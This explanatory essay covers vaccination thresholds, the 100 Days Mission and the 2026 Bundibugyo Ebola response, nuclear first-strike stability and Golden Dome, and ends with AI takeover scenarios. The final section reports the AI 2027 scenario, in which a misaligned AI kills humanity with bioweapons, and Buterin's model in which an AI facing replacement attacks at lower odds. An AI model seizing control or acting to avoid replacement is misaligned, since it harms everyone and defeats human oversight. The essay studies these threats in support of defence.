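A vaccination campaign can stop an outbreak without reaching everybody. The coverage it needs depends on *R*₀, the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune. Suppose a fraction *p* of the population is immune and people mix at random. Each case then infects *R*₀ × (1 − *p*) others on average. The outbreak shrinks if that number is below one, which happens when:

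*p* > 1 − 1/*R*₀

This is the herd immunity threshold. Real vaccines do not make everyone immune. If a vaccine prevents infection in a fraction *E* of the people who receive it, vaccinating a share *c* of the population makes *c* × *E* of them immune, so coverage has to satisfy:

*c* > (1 − 1/*R*₀) / *E*

To stop an outbreak of a virus with an *R*₀ of 3, two-thirds of the population must be immune. If the vaccine prevents 80 percent of infections, the health service must vaccinate at least 83 percent of people. If a new variant then raises *R*₀ to 6, 83 percent of people must be immune and the required coverage rises to 104 percent, so this vaccine alone could no longer stop the outbreak.

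The formula uses the vaccine's effect on infection, which is harder to measure than its effect on illness. The first COVID-19 vaccines prevented about 95 percent of symptomatic disease, but a vaccinated person who feels well may still infect others. *Epidemiological Differences in the Impact of COVID-19 Vaccination* therefore models two cases: the vaccine prevents both infection and disease, or it prevents only disease. In the second case, no level of coverage produces herd immunity, although the vaccine still protects the people who receive it.

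An outbreak can also grow where national average coverage is above the threshold, because people do not mix at random. Take two towns of equal size whose residents rarely meet, and a perfect vaccine against a virus with an *R*₀ of 3. If one town vaccinates 95 percent of its people and the other 45 percent, average coverage is 70 percent, which is above the threshold, but each case in the second town still infects an average of 1.65 others, so the outbreak there grows. Uneven contact sometimes helps, since people who meet many others tend to catch the virus early, and their immunity then prevents more transmission than the average person's would.

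If immunity wanes, a slow vaccination campaign may never reach the two-thirds threshold. Suppose a country vaccinates its whole population at a steady pace over 12 months, and protection against infection lasts six months. People vaccinated in January lose their protection in July, so no more than half the population is ever immune at once. Giving the same number of doses over three months would take the country past the threshold, though only for a few months without boosters.

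England's advisers recommended vaccinating older and vulnerable people against COVID-19 first, to prevent as much disease as possible, even though younger people may have spread more of the virus. Keeling, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *The impacts of SARS-CoV-2 vaccine dose separation and targeting*, modelled the alternatives and found that this order had the biggest immediate impact. When a disease is much more dangerous for some people than for others, vaccinating those at highest risk first can therefore prevent many of the deaths long before overall coverage is high.

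### What a vaccine on day 100 would have changed

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, proposed the 100 Days Mission in 2021. It aims to develop a vaccine against a new threat within 100 days, about a third of the time COVID-19 vaccines took. The G7 and G20 support the mission, and its backers have extended the goal to tests and treatments. In an announcement by CEPI (2026), a British minister described the goal as products "ready for approval" by day 100, so production and delivery could still take many months after that.

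Barnsley and colleagues simulated the COVID-19 pandemic with an earlier vaccine to estimate what the mission might have achieved. Their model tracks people as they become infected, infectious and then immune. They fitted it to excess deaths (deaths above the normal number) in 180 countries and territories, excluding China. In the simulation, they started vaccination 232 days earlier everywhere but kept each country's actual pace. The first doses therefore went out on 20 April 2020, 100 days after scientists published the virus's sequence.

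The researchers also tested a version with better supply and delivery. In that version, no country runs out of doses, and every country vaccinates at least 40 percent of its people in the first year and gives boosters to 40 percent in the second. Governments with earlier vaccines would probably have reopened earlier, so the researchers ran each version with three policies on restrictions such as school closures and stay-at-home orders.

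| Deaths averted by the end of 2021 | Restrictions as in reality | Lifted gradually, schools first | Lifted over two months |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Vaccine on day 100 | 8.33 million | 7.12 million | 5.76 million |
| Vaccine on day 100, with better supply and delivery | 11.01 million | 10.30 million | 9.20 million |

The 8.33 million deaths amount to 57 percent of all excess deaths in the period. Better supply and delivery would have saved another 2.7 million people with restrictions unchanged, or 3.4 million with the fastest reopening. The fastest reopening would have spared the average country 70 days of restrictions with the early vaccine alone, and 133 days with the other improvements added.

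Lower-middle-income countries would have avoided the most deaths, 4.8 million of the 8.33 million. Many had vaccinated few people when the delta variant arrived. High-income countries would have avoided 1.33 million deaths, since their actual campaigns had already prevented about eight million. Low-income countries would have avoided only 260,000, partly because their populations are smaller and younger, and partly because the basic scenario does not speed up their slow vaccination campaigns.

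These results assume a great deal about what developers could have done by April 2020. By the 20th of that month, only five weeks had passed since Moderna's first volunteer received a dose, and BioNTech had not begun human trials. Regulators would have needed a way to judge the vaccine without a long trial. CEPI's supporters hope to provide one by preparing vaccines for whole families of viruses in advance, and by finding signs in the blood that predict whether a person is protected. Manufacturers would also have had to work much faster, because matching the actual pace of vaccination from the earlier start date would have meant giving a billion doses by early September 2020.

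The model also assumes that the virus's history would have been the same. Barnsley and colleagues acknowledge that earlier vaccination could have delayed or hastened new variants, and that people who knew a vaccine was coming might have been more or less careful. The 8.33 million figure is therefore a reasonable guide to how many lives would have been saved in 2020 and 2021 by having vaccines 232 days earlier, but a poor forecast of how many the mission will save in the next pandemic. CEPI funded the work, although the researchers say they had full freedom in designing it.

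### The mission's first large test

In 2026 CEPI had to attempt the mission in a real epidemic. On 15 May the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak of Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus, which spreads through contact with bodily fluids. Researchers had identified the virus in 2007 but had focused on a more common relative, and Bundibugyo had caused only two earlier outbreaks, according to Gavi's *Can two new vaccines help turn the tide against Bundibugyo Ebola?*. A licensed vaccine, Ervebo, protects against that relative, but nobody knew whether it would work against Bundibugyo.

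Developers moved quickly in the Bundibugyo emergency. CEPI signed its first contracts within two weeks of the international emergency declaration, according to *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* by its employees Lurie and Kelland (2026). The Serum Institute of India took 14 days to make enough of the University of Oxford's vaccine for the first trials. Volunteers received the first experimental doses 80 days after the first reported case, less than half the time it took in the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016.

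The virus spread faster than researchers could develop a vaccine. *The Hunt for a New Ebola Vaccine* (allAfrica, 2026) reported 359 confirmed cases and 61 deaths in early June. By day 100, in late August, there were more than 5,515 cases and 2,642 deaths, and no approved vaccine (Cullinan, *Ebola At 100 Days*, 2026). By 29 November, DR Congo had recorded 12,366 cases and 6,082 deaths (Xinhua, *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo*, 2026). Even a vaccine ready on day 100 would have come too late for more than two-fifths of those 6,082 people.

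On 30 November, 199 days after the outbreak was declared, researchers gave the Oxford vaccine to the first participants in a trial to test whether it prevents the disease. CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026) reports that the Serum Institute had already made about 620,000 doses. As with COVID-19, proving that the vaccine works has taken much longer than designing it, but this time the manufacturer already has doses in stock.

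The trial uses ring vaccination, in which health workers vaccinate the contacts of each confirmed case. This can contain an outbreak without vaccinating most of the population, but only if health workers find the contacts in time. Lurie and Kelland write that case reporting and contact tracing were far too weak in August to support an effective rollout. An earlier vaccine would have had the same problem.

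Money has also been short. In January, the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) concluded that the target was "not yet achievable in many areas". The United States, Britain, Germany and France had all cut funding for global health and research in 2025. Work on treatments lost the most money, and the United States closed its research centres for new antiviral drugs. By late August, CEPI still needed $128 million to keep its Bundibugyo programme on schedule. In September, Norway and Britain pledged up to $240 million of the $2.5 billion CEPI is seeking for 2027 to 2031. For comparison, the WHO estimated that the world spent $99 billion on vaccinations in 2021.

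### Defences that work before anyone identifies the virus

Vaccines will probably keep arriving after the first wave, so some researchers want defences that people can install beforehand. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist and co-founder of the biosecurity group SecureBio, argues for this in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022). The omicron variant infected about a quarter of Americans and perhaps half of Europeans within 100 days of being sequenced. A virus released deliberately in several airports would spread even faster, and its makers might have chosen it to resist known vaccines and drugs. Esvelt supports faster vaccines but thinks countries also need ways to stop infection itself.

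Even a partial barrier to infection can gain a lot of time. Suppose each case of a new virus infects three others, and each round of infection takes five days. Unchecked, a single case would lead to 3.5 billion new infections in the twentieth round, on day 100, although the virus would start running out of people to infect well before then. If cleaner air and other measures halved transmission everywhere, the twentieth round would have about 3,300 infections. Halving transmission would also lower the herd immunity threshold from 67 percent to 33 percent. A country that immunised 10 percent of its people a month would then reach the threshold in a little over three months instead of nearly seven.

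**Respirators** could keep essential services running. Esvelt wants governments to stockpile improved powered respirators, which use a battery-driven pump to blow filtered air into a mask. Workers in food, water, energy and policing make up 4.6 percent of the US population, or just over 10 percent with healthcare and critical manufacturing included. In 2022 Esvelt estimated that equipment for one-seventh of a population, with plans to deliver it, would cost less than $300 a person. If that means $300 per worker equipped, a country of 70 million could equip ten million workers for less than $3 billion.

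Stockpiles also need upkeep, because batteries, seals and straps deteriorate. If the equipment lasted ten years, replacing it would cost the same country up to $300 million a year, whether or not a pandemic came. Having enough equipment would not guarantee protection either. In Esvelt's example, a person sharing a small room with a measles patient might face 10,000 infectious units of virus, and a good filter would still let through between one and six. Wearers could also infect themselves while taking the equipment off. They would need to find it comfortable enough to wear all day and trust it enough to go to work during a deadly pandemic. No affordable model met all these requirements when Esvelt wrote.

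**Cleaner indoor air** from a ventilation system protects everyone in a building without their having to do anything. Passenger aircraft replace their cabin air more than 20 times an hour in flight, and the coronavirus spread less in them than in other indoor spaces. Ventilating ordinary buildings that well is expensive and often noisy. Ultraviolet lamps that shine across the upper part of a room can disinfect the air at somewhat lower cost, but they need high ceilings. Both methods work best against virus that has drifted around a room, and they protect two people talking face to face much less.

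**Far-ultraviolet light** might protect people at closer range. It has a shorter wavelength than the ultraviolet light in older germicidal lamps, and the outermost layer of skin and the eye's tear film absorb it before it reaches living cells. Lamps could therefore shine directly on people. Esvelt reports that a dose of 1 to 2 millijoules per square centimetre removes about 90 percent of the germs in air or on surfaces.

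How well the lamps work depends on how much light is safe, and in 2022 expert bodies disagreed about that. An American body that sets workplace limits allowed 478 millijoules a day on the skin, while an international commission allowed 23. If the dose were spread evenly over an eight-hour day, the lamps would remove 90 percent of germs every one to two minutes at the American limit and every 20 to 40 minutes at the international one. Even the faster rate would be too slow to stop a virus as contagious as measles from passing between people in conversation. The lamps can also produce ozone, which is harmful to breathe.

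Esvelt acknowledged that nobody had yet tested whether far-ultraviolet light reduces transmission between people. Researchers could test this by installing lamps at many sites, switching them on at a randomly chosen half of the sites, and comparing infections over a year.

If the lamps did prevent ordinary colds and flu, employers might buy them even without the risk of a pandemic. Common infections cost the United States about $2,000 per worker in 2017. But the lamps cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year per 100 square metres at 2022 prices, or $1,000 to $2,000 for a worker with ten square metres of space. At those prices they would have to prevent at least half of the losses from infection to cover their cost. Esvelt hoped that light-emitting diodes would be much cheaper, but they first had to become at least 50 times more efficient.

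Early detection tells people sooner that they need protection, although it does not block infection. Laboratories can sequence all the genetic material in wastewater from aircraft and airports and look for any sequence that is becoming exponentially more common, without knowing in advance what they are looking for. Esvelt estimated that a system that could detect every such threat in people and the environment would cost a couple of billion dollars a year, and that one covering only air travellers might cost tens or hundreds of millions. SecureBio has since published research on sampling indoor air and on which samples would reveal a hidden outbreak soonest.

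These defences don't require knowledge of the particular virus, but their effectiveness depends on how it spreads. Cleaner air and far-ultraviolet light would do little against Bundibugyo virus, for which health workers need gowns and gloves. The value of an early warning also depends on the response. If infections double every five days, a warning two weeks earlier comes when about one-seventh as many people are infected. A government with stockpiled respirators could hand them out that week, while one without them would have to start ordering at the same time as everyone else.

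## Nuclear missiles: when building a shield gives a rival reason to strike

Unlike a virus, a rival government can react to a missile shield while it is still being built. It may build more missiles or, in the worst case, attack before the shield is ready. The phrase "window of vulnerability" became famous through an earlier nuclear dispute in the late 1970s, when many American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy most American land-based missiles in a surprise attack.

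### The feared attack on American silos

In the 1970s both superpowers began putting several warheads on each intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and aiming each warhead at a different target. This favoured whoever fired first, because one missile could now destroy several enemy missiles in their underground silos. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) recounts American analysts' calculation that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy about 90 percent of American ICBMs by firing only 210 of its own 1,400.

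The United States had 1,047 silos, so an attack with two warheads per silo needed 2,094 warheads, which about 210 missiles could carry at ten apiece. If each warhead had a 68 percent chance of destroying its silo, independently of the other, about 10 percent of the silos would survive. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Soviet Military Power* reports a more cautious Pentagon estimate from 1981, which gave each warhead on the largest Soviet missile a better than even chance of destroying a silo. Two such warheads, again acting independently, would have at least a 75 percent chance.

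The odds depend heavily on accuracy. Engineers measure it by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle around the target in which half the warheads land. If an explosion within a distance *R* destroys the silo, a standard approximation for one warhead's chance of success is:

1 − 0.5ᵏ, where *k* = (*R* / CEP)²

Suppose *R* is 250 metres. A warhead with a CEP of 250 metres then has a 50 percent chance of destroying a silo, and two warheads have a 75 percent chance. With a CEP of 400 metres, the chances fall to 24 percent and 42 percent, so more than half the silos survive even if two warheads are aimed at each.

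Even a perfect attack on the silos would have left the United States with nuclear-armed submarines and bombers. Paul Nitze, a former deputy defence secretary, argued in 1976 that the Soviet Union could still gain an advantage by attacking first, because its larger missiles would leave it able to deliver a greater total payload with its remaining missiles and bombers than the United States could with its own.

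Critics of the SALT II arms treaty, including Nitze, also argued that a president left without ICBMs might give in rather than retaliate. Only ICBMs were accurate enough to threaten Soviet silos. Without them, the president could retaliate only against cities, knowing that the Soviet Union had enough missiles in reserve to destroy American cities in return. Soviet leaders who expected the president to give in could press harder in any crisis without firing a missile.

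On this view, the window would open in the early 1980s, when the Soviet Union had accurate missiles, and close in the mid to late 1980s, when the United States had comparable ones. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Soviet Vulnerabilities*, former secretary of state Henry Kissinger expected five to seven dangerous years.

### Where to put the MX missile

The new American missile, the MX, would carry ten accurate warheads. In an ordinary silo it would be an even more tempting target than the missiles it replaced, so the government spent years looking for somewhere safer. President Carter planned to move 200 missiles secretly among 4,600 shelters. The Soviet Union would have had to attack every shelter. At two warheads per shelter, it would have needed 9,200 warheads to destroy the 2,000 on the MX missiles. A U.S. Senate hearing put the cost of the basing at up to $20 billion, and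 people who lived near the proposed sites objected to how much land it would take. The Soviet Union might also have been able to add warheads as cheaply as the United States could add shelters.

President Reagan's administration then proposed packing 100 new silos close together, so that the first Soviet explosions would destroy the warheads arriving behind them. Nobody knew for certain whether this would work. In January 1983 Reagan asked a commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired general, to find a solution.

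The President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983) accepted that the Soviet Union could probably destroy almost all the silos. But it objected to judging the silos alone, because an attack on them would interfere with an attack on the bombers. If the Soviet Union launched both attacks at once, missiles from its submarines near the coast would hit the bomber bases more than a quarter of an hour before ICBMs from the Soviet Union hit the silos, and the president could launch the American ICBMs in between. If it timed both attacks to land together, the United States would detect the ICBM launches early enough for most of its alert bombers to take off.

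The commission therefore recommended putting 100 MX missiles in existing silos. For the longer term, it proposed a small missile with a single warhead, to be ready in the early 1990s. An attacker that uses two warheads to destroy one of these small missiles loses from the exchange, whereas it would gain by using two to destroy a missile carrying ten. The commission put the five-year cost of its programme at $19.9 billion, against $22.9 billion for the closely spaced silos.

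The plan was partly a political compromise, and it left a valuable new missile in silos that the commission considered vulnerable. Reagan endorsed it on 19 April, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The United States deployed only 50 MX missiles, and cancelled the small missile after the Cold War.

### Whether the window was real

Soviet missiles were less accurate than American planners feared. Podvig studied the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who had advised the Communist Party leadership on the defence industry. US intelligence had credited the improved missiles that the Soviet Union began testing in 1977 with a CEP of 220 to 280 metres. One series of Soviet test flights showed a CEP of about 400 metres, and the other new missiles performed similarly. Missiles accurate to 220 metres did not enter service until 1988. Podvig calculated that even in 1991 the Soviet force barely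 had the ability to destroy silos that American estimates had given it a decade earlier. His calculation may still overstate that ability, because the test flights covered about 6,300 kilometres and missiles in a real attack would have flown at least 8,000.

American analysts also overestimated how many Soviet missiles would survive an American attack, a number Nitze's comparison depended on. They thought Soviet silos could withstand pressures of 5,000 pounds per square inch or more, but in 1979 none was built for more than 1,500, and about 41 percent could withstand no more than 150.

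The other American forces made a Soviet attack look reckless even on the pessimistic estimates. In 1983 the United States had about 5,000 warheads on submarines, so about 2,500 would have remained even if half the submarines had been in port and the attack had destroyed every one of those. US intelligence estimated that the American forces left after an attack on the silos could destroy more than 70 percent of the Soviet Union's economic value.

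The intelligence estimates therefore placed the threat about ten years too early, and the public debate treated the loss of one type of weapon as the loss of the whole deterrent. The commission largely corrected the second mistake without knowing about the first. Until then, fear of the window helped to justify the MX and a more accurate submarine missile, and eventually a missile defence programme.

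Soviet officials had a similar fear. Virtually all of those interviewed after the Cold War said they had believed the United States was preparing to strike first, according to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. They had seen in satellite photographs that American silos were close together and relatively poorly protected. Missiles that are easy to destroy are most useful to a country that fires first, so the weakness that worried Americans could also look threatening to Soviet officials.

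### Why a partial shield can be dangerous

In March 1983 Reagan proposed a nationwide missile defence, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative. A shield that stopped every missile would protect its owner whoever fired first, but one that could stop only a limited number would work much better against an arsenal already damaged by a first strike than against a full attack.

In an invented example, countries A and B each have 1,000 warheads, and a first strike destroys 90 percent of the victim's. The table shows how many of B's warheads reach A, depending on the size of A's shield.

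| Warheads A's shield can stop | B attacks first | B retaliates after A attacks first |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 100 | 900 | 0 |
| 500 | 500 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

Without a shield, A would suffer 100 nuclear explosions after striking first, enough to deter almost any government. A shield that stops 100 warheads would prevent those explosions but still leave A open to 900 if B struck first. In a crisis, A is therefore tempted to attack, and B, knowing this, is tempted to fire before it loses its missiles. Once the shield can stop all 1,000 warheads, striking first gives A no further protection, although B is at A's mercy unless it has a shield too.

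Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, compare the expected outcome of striking first with that of waiting and risking an enemy attack. They call a situation stable if neither side thinks the other has a motive to strike first in a crisis. Suppose country A counted only the explosions on its own territory. Without a shield, it would do better to wait unless it put the chance of an attack by its rival, B, above 10 percent. With a shield that stops 100 of B's weapons, any chance of attack would favour striking first. Real leaders should be much more cautious than this calculation implies, because they would have to trust their country's survival to an untested shield.

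The danger is greatest when the shield can stop everything that survives a first strike but not everything B starts with. If B has *F* warheads, a share *s* of them would survive, and the shield can stop *K*, this happens when:

*s* × *F* ≤ *K* < *F*

In the example, the dangerous range runs from 100 to 999 warheads. If B moves half its warheads to submarines that A cannot find, 550 survive a first strike, and A's shield removes the penalty for attacking only if it can stop all 550. If 95 percent of B's warheads would survive, the dangerous range almost disappears.

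A half-built shield therefore does not have to cause a crisis. Kent and DeValk (1986) analysed the transition to a full shield for RAND, an American research institute, in *Strategic Defenses and the Transition to Assured Survival*. They concluded that the United States could complete a shield without giving either superpower a great incentive to strike first, as long as the defences were very hard to destroy. A stable transition was less likely if the defences were vulnerable, or if both sides kept adding weapons that could destroy silos but did not protect their own missiles. For example, if A and B both had complete shields but either could disable the other's in a surprise attack, whoever moved first could destroy the other country and stop its retaliation.

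A small shield may also be safe. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, found that the superpowers could build a level of defence against accidental launches and attacks by other countries without undermining stability, but that the first phase of the planned American system seemed to exceed that level. They also thought bombers were essential to any transition to defences. Bombers can still retaliate because missile interceptors do not stop them, and they take hours to arrive, so they are poor weapons for a surprise attack.

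Nitze, by then an adviser to Reagan, set out criteria for deployment in a speech in February 1985. The defences had to work and be able to survive an attack. They also had to be cost-effective at the margin, meaning that stopping one more warhead had to cost less than adding one. If an extra interceptor costs $10 million and an extra warhead $5 million, a rival can cancel every improvement at half the price, and the shield may never get beyond the dangerous range.

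### Attacking before the balance shifts

A country may also attack outside a crisis because it expects to be weaker later. The political scientist James Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why negotiation can fail to prevent this. The country that is growing stronger may sincerely promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody can hold it to the promise once it is stronger.

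Suppose A and B dispute something worth 100 units, and a war would cost each of them 10. B would have a 60 percent chance of winning today, so fighting now is worth 50 to B and 30 to A on average. Both would do better with a permanent deal that gives B 55 and A 45. But after A completes its shield, B's chance of winning would fall to 20 percent, and B could expect only about 20 units from any bargain. A could tear up the earlier deal at that point, so B must choose between fighting now, which is worth 50, and waiting, which is worth about 20.

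In this simple version, B gains by attacking if:

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) × *V* > *c*

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are B's chances of winning before and after the shift, *V* is the value of what they dispute, and *c* is B's cost of war. In the example, 40 is greater than 10. A could still prevent the war by immediately giving B something worth more than 30 that A could never take back.

Nuclear weapons make *c* enormous. If B would lose 500 units in the war instead of 10, no shift in strength could justify it. A preventive attack makes sense only if B expects to avoid most of the retaliation, or is convinced that A will otherwise destroy it later. Governments have held back in such situations. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the late 1940s, although it knew its nuclear monopoly would end, and the Soviet Union did not attack when Reagan announced his shield. The Soviet case is weaker evidence,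 because the shield never came close to working.

B usually has better options than war, such as building more missiles or adding decoys. It also has to predict the shift correctly, and the dispute over American silos shows how wrong such predictions can be. A government that wrongly believes a window exists may still act on that belief. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, the engineer Eric Drexler applies the point to AI, arguing that if one power became confident of winning a race for a decisive lead, a rival might see a threat to its existence and strike first.

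### Golden Dome

For decades the United States limited its defences against Russian and Chinese missiles. The reasoning was that a strong shield might provoke rivals to build more weapons, or to strike first in a crisis because they feared that a protected United States would (National Institute for Public Policy, 2025). The existing interceptors are meant to stop only limited attacks.

President Trump changed the aim in January 2025 by ordering a shield against missile attacks of every kind, including those from major powers. The administration calls it Golden Dome. In a letter to Congress's budget analysts, Senator Merkley, a critic of the plan, called it a fundamental shift in policy.

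Trump expected the whole system to be working before January 2029, according to PBS's *Trump's Golden Dome estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). The newest schedule is slower and begins with smaller threats. In September 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said the first stage would be complete by 2028. It would connect existing systems to defend against hostile states with few missiles and against "decapitation", a surprise attack on the country's leaders. The second stage, due by 2035, would rely on new technology such as directed-energy weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). Even on this schedule, the shield will remain partial for at least seven years after the first stage.

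Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. In *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyses spending for Congress, estimates about $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a shield that broadly matches Trump's order. The two estimates cover different periods and perhaps different systems. CBO had to assume a design because the Pentagon had not published one and refused its requests for briefings. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute has calculated costs from $250 billion to $2.4 trillion, depending mostly on the number of interceptors in space, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*.

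CBO's design has 7,800 interceptors in orbit but could engage only ten ICBMs launched at about the same time. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes the explanation that an interceptor has to reach a missile in the three to five minutes while its engines are burning, so it must orbit only 300 to 500 kilometres up. At that height satellites cannot stay above one place, and most are too far from the launch site at any moment. Firing two interceptors at each of ten missiles requires 20 within reach, and keeping 20 within reach at all times requires thousands in orbit. Air resistance also limits each satellite's life to about five years, so the United States would need roughly 30,000 over 20 years.

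These interceptors would cost $743 billion, or about $74 billion for each of the ten missiles. A rival could build an eleventh missile for a tiny fraction of that, so this layer fails Nitze's test of cost. It may also fail his test of survival, because an attacker who destroyed the 20 or so interceptors within reach just before launching would open a gap until others moved into range. TWZ notes that protecting the constellation could add considerably to its cost.

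The ground-based layers would stop more missiles, but CBO expects a full-scale Russian or Chinese attack to overwhelm the system. After a first strike, Russia would probably still have more warheads on its submarines and mobile missiles than the shield could stop, which would keep the shield below the dangerous range. China has more reason to worry because its arsenal is much smaller. Both governments will also judge the shield by what they think it might become, and they are more likely to assume the worst because the design is secret.

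In a joint statement on 8 May 2025, Russia and China called the plan deeply destabilising and criticised its preparations for combat in space. In 2018, President Putin had already announced new nuclear weapons to counter American defences, including a nuclear-powered underwater drone that no missile interceptor could stop (Russell, *Diverging Objectives*). CBO thinks that Russia and China might enlarge their arsenals even though they could already overwhelm the shield. An arms race therefore looks much more likely than a preventive attack.

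Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation supports a shield partly because the United States now faces two large nuclear rivals. In *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World* (2026), he argues that mutual vulnerability no longer works because any two of the three powers could combine to disarm the third. If each had 1,000 warheads, two could aim 2,000 at the third. This is a good reason to protect American missiles, but more submarines would also help, without weakening other countries' ability to retaliate.

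Congress may delay Golden Dome before any rival reacts to it. General Guetlein warned in August that the programme would not exist unless Congress made its funding a priority (Novelly, 2026, *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*). In November the Senate's appropriations committee drafted a bill that cut most of a $17 billion request (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*). The programme's deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said that work was continuing with money from the previous year (DefenseScoop, 2026, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*). Twelve companies have passed ground tests of parts for the space interceptors, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027.

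### Building shields together

Countries could reduce the danger by choosing carefully what to defend first. In the 1980s the Heritage Foundation's *Managing the Transition from Nuclear Offense to Strategic Defense* proposed a decades-long transition that would begin with missile silos. Interceptors around A's silos make a first strike by B less rewarding but leave B able to retaliate against A's cities. The Scowcroft commission also considered silos easier to defend than a whole country, but it found no technology good enough to deploy in 1983. B would still need assurance that A could not quickly turn the silo defences into a national shield.

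Rivals could also build shields at the same pace. At the 1986 Reykjavik summit, Reagan offered to share missile defence technology with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe him and replied that the United States would not even share dairy equipment. Reagan may have been sincere, but a later president could have withdrawn the offer once the American shield was ready.

In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler proposes that rival powers deploy defensive systems together, on a very large scale. Instead of relying on trust, they would let one another check that they were not building offensive systems. Advanced AI would design and produce the defensive systems quickly, and would help create inspections that reveal violations without exposing legitimate secrets. Governments could stay on their present course while they prepared detailed plans, then switch to those plans when the risks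 of an arms race had become harder to ignore.

Nitze's cost test assumes that a rival is free to answer every interceptor with another missile, which the agreement would prevent. If both sides limit their missiles and verify the limits, they can build far more interceptors than missiles, and the shields can work even if an interceptor costs more than a missile.

Drexler illustrates the choice between cooperating and seeking domination with made-up payoffs. Each side gets 95 if both cooperate. If only one seeks domination, it gets 100 and the other loses 100. If both seek it, the result for each is uncertain, between −100 and 100. Drexler argues that informed governments with confidence in each other would cooperate. Without that confidence, the same payoffs favour conflict. If the uncertain outcome averages zero, a side that seeks domination gets 100 instead of 95 against a cooperative rival,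 and an average of zero instead of −100 against an aggressive one.

Verification can reverse this result if inspectors catch a violation early enough for the other side to respond. Cheating would then lead to an arms race worth zero, while cooperation would be worth 95. But faster weapons production could require much earlier detection. If a cheater needs two years to build a decisive force and inspectors notice after six months, its rival has 18 months to catch up. If automated factories cut the two years to six months, inspectors who still took six months to notice would leave the rival no time to catch up.

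Drexler expects governments to resist because they do not realise that joint defence is possible, their military institutions exist to win conflicts, and they fear that a rival will exploit any concession. He proposes putting pressure on them, mainly by warning where an unrestrained arms race would lead. Such warnings may not persuade a government if the country issuing them is building its own shield. Space interceptors add to the suspicion because a weapon that can hit a rising missile may also be able to hit a satellite. The Pentagon will not brief Congress's own budget analysts on its design, so it is unlikely to open that design to Russian and Chinese inspectors.

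Any government can make its own missiles harder to destroy without waiting for an agreement. The Soviet Union did so from 1985 by deploying the Topol, a road-mobile missile. A rival that cannot find such missiles cannot rely on a small shield to stop the ones that survive its attack. But mobile missiles are also harder for inspectors to count, which could make a later agreement to limit them more difficult.

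## AI takeover: could defences be ready in time?

Researchers call an AI misaligned if it pursues goals its developers did not intend. A misaligned AI that was also superintelligent, meaning far better than people at almost everything, might be able to take control from humanity. AI developers may well ask AI systems to build the defences against AI, and one of those systems could itself be the threat. Toner meant adaptation buffers for human misuse of AI, and has little hope that they would stop a takeover.

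Nobody has seen an AI takeover, so the debate is mostly about scenarios. Evidence bears on only a few of their premises, mainly those about how fast AI is improving.

### An attack in 2030, and why it might fail

The exchange began with *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). In one of its two endings, the American company OpenBrain wrongly believes that it has aligned its AI and keeps racing a Chinese rival, DeepCent. An AI called Consensus-1 ends up running the world. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities and lets them spread silently to almost everyone. It then triggers them with a chemical spray and uses drones to kill the few survivors.

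In *My response to AI 2027* (July 2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, accepts the scenario's speed for the sake of argument. He objects that the leading AI gains almost unlimited power while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though the scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn fields into factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to put sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings.

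Buterin estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne diseases fourfold. Telling infected people immediately to isolate could cut it threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system in the airways could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together, these measures would cut spread by a factor of 18. If each case of a virus as contagious as measles would otherwise infect 15 people, it would now infect fewer than one on average, and the outbreak would shrink.

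These factors are rough guesses that assume everyone adopts all three measures. If each measure worked in a random half of the encounters where the virus could spread, together they would cut transmission less than threefold, and each case would still infect about five people. Buterin also admits that the measures would not stop mosquito-sized killer drones or "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's normal molecules.

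He claims that a high chance of even partial failure could deter an AI that already holds a powerful position, though he does not expect a clean victory for humans. Suppose the AI values full control at 100, its present position at 80 and a failed attack at zero. It gains by attacking only if its chance of success is above 80 percent. But an AI that expects its developer to replace it soon might value its present position at only 10, and would then attack at any chance of success above 10 percent.

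Buterin names three conditions for collective defence. Local authorities outside Consensus-1's control must run physical security. Consensus-1 must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once, and it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to mount a defence.

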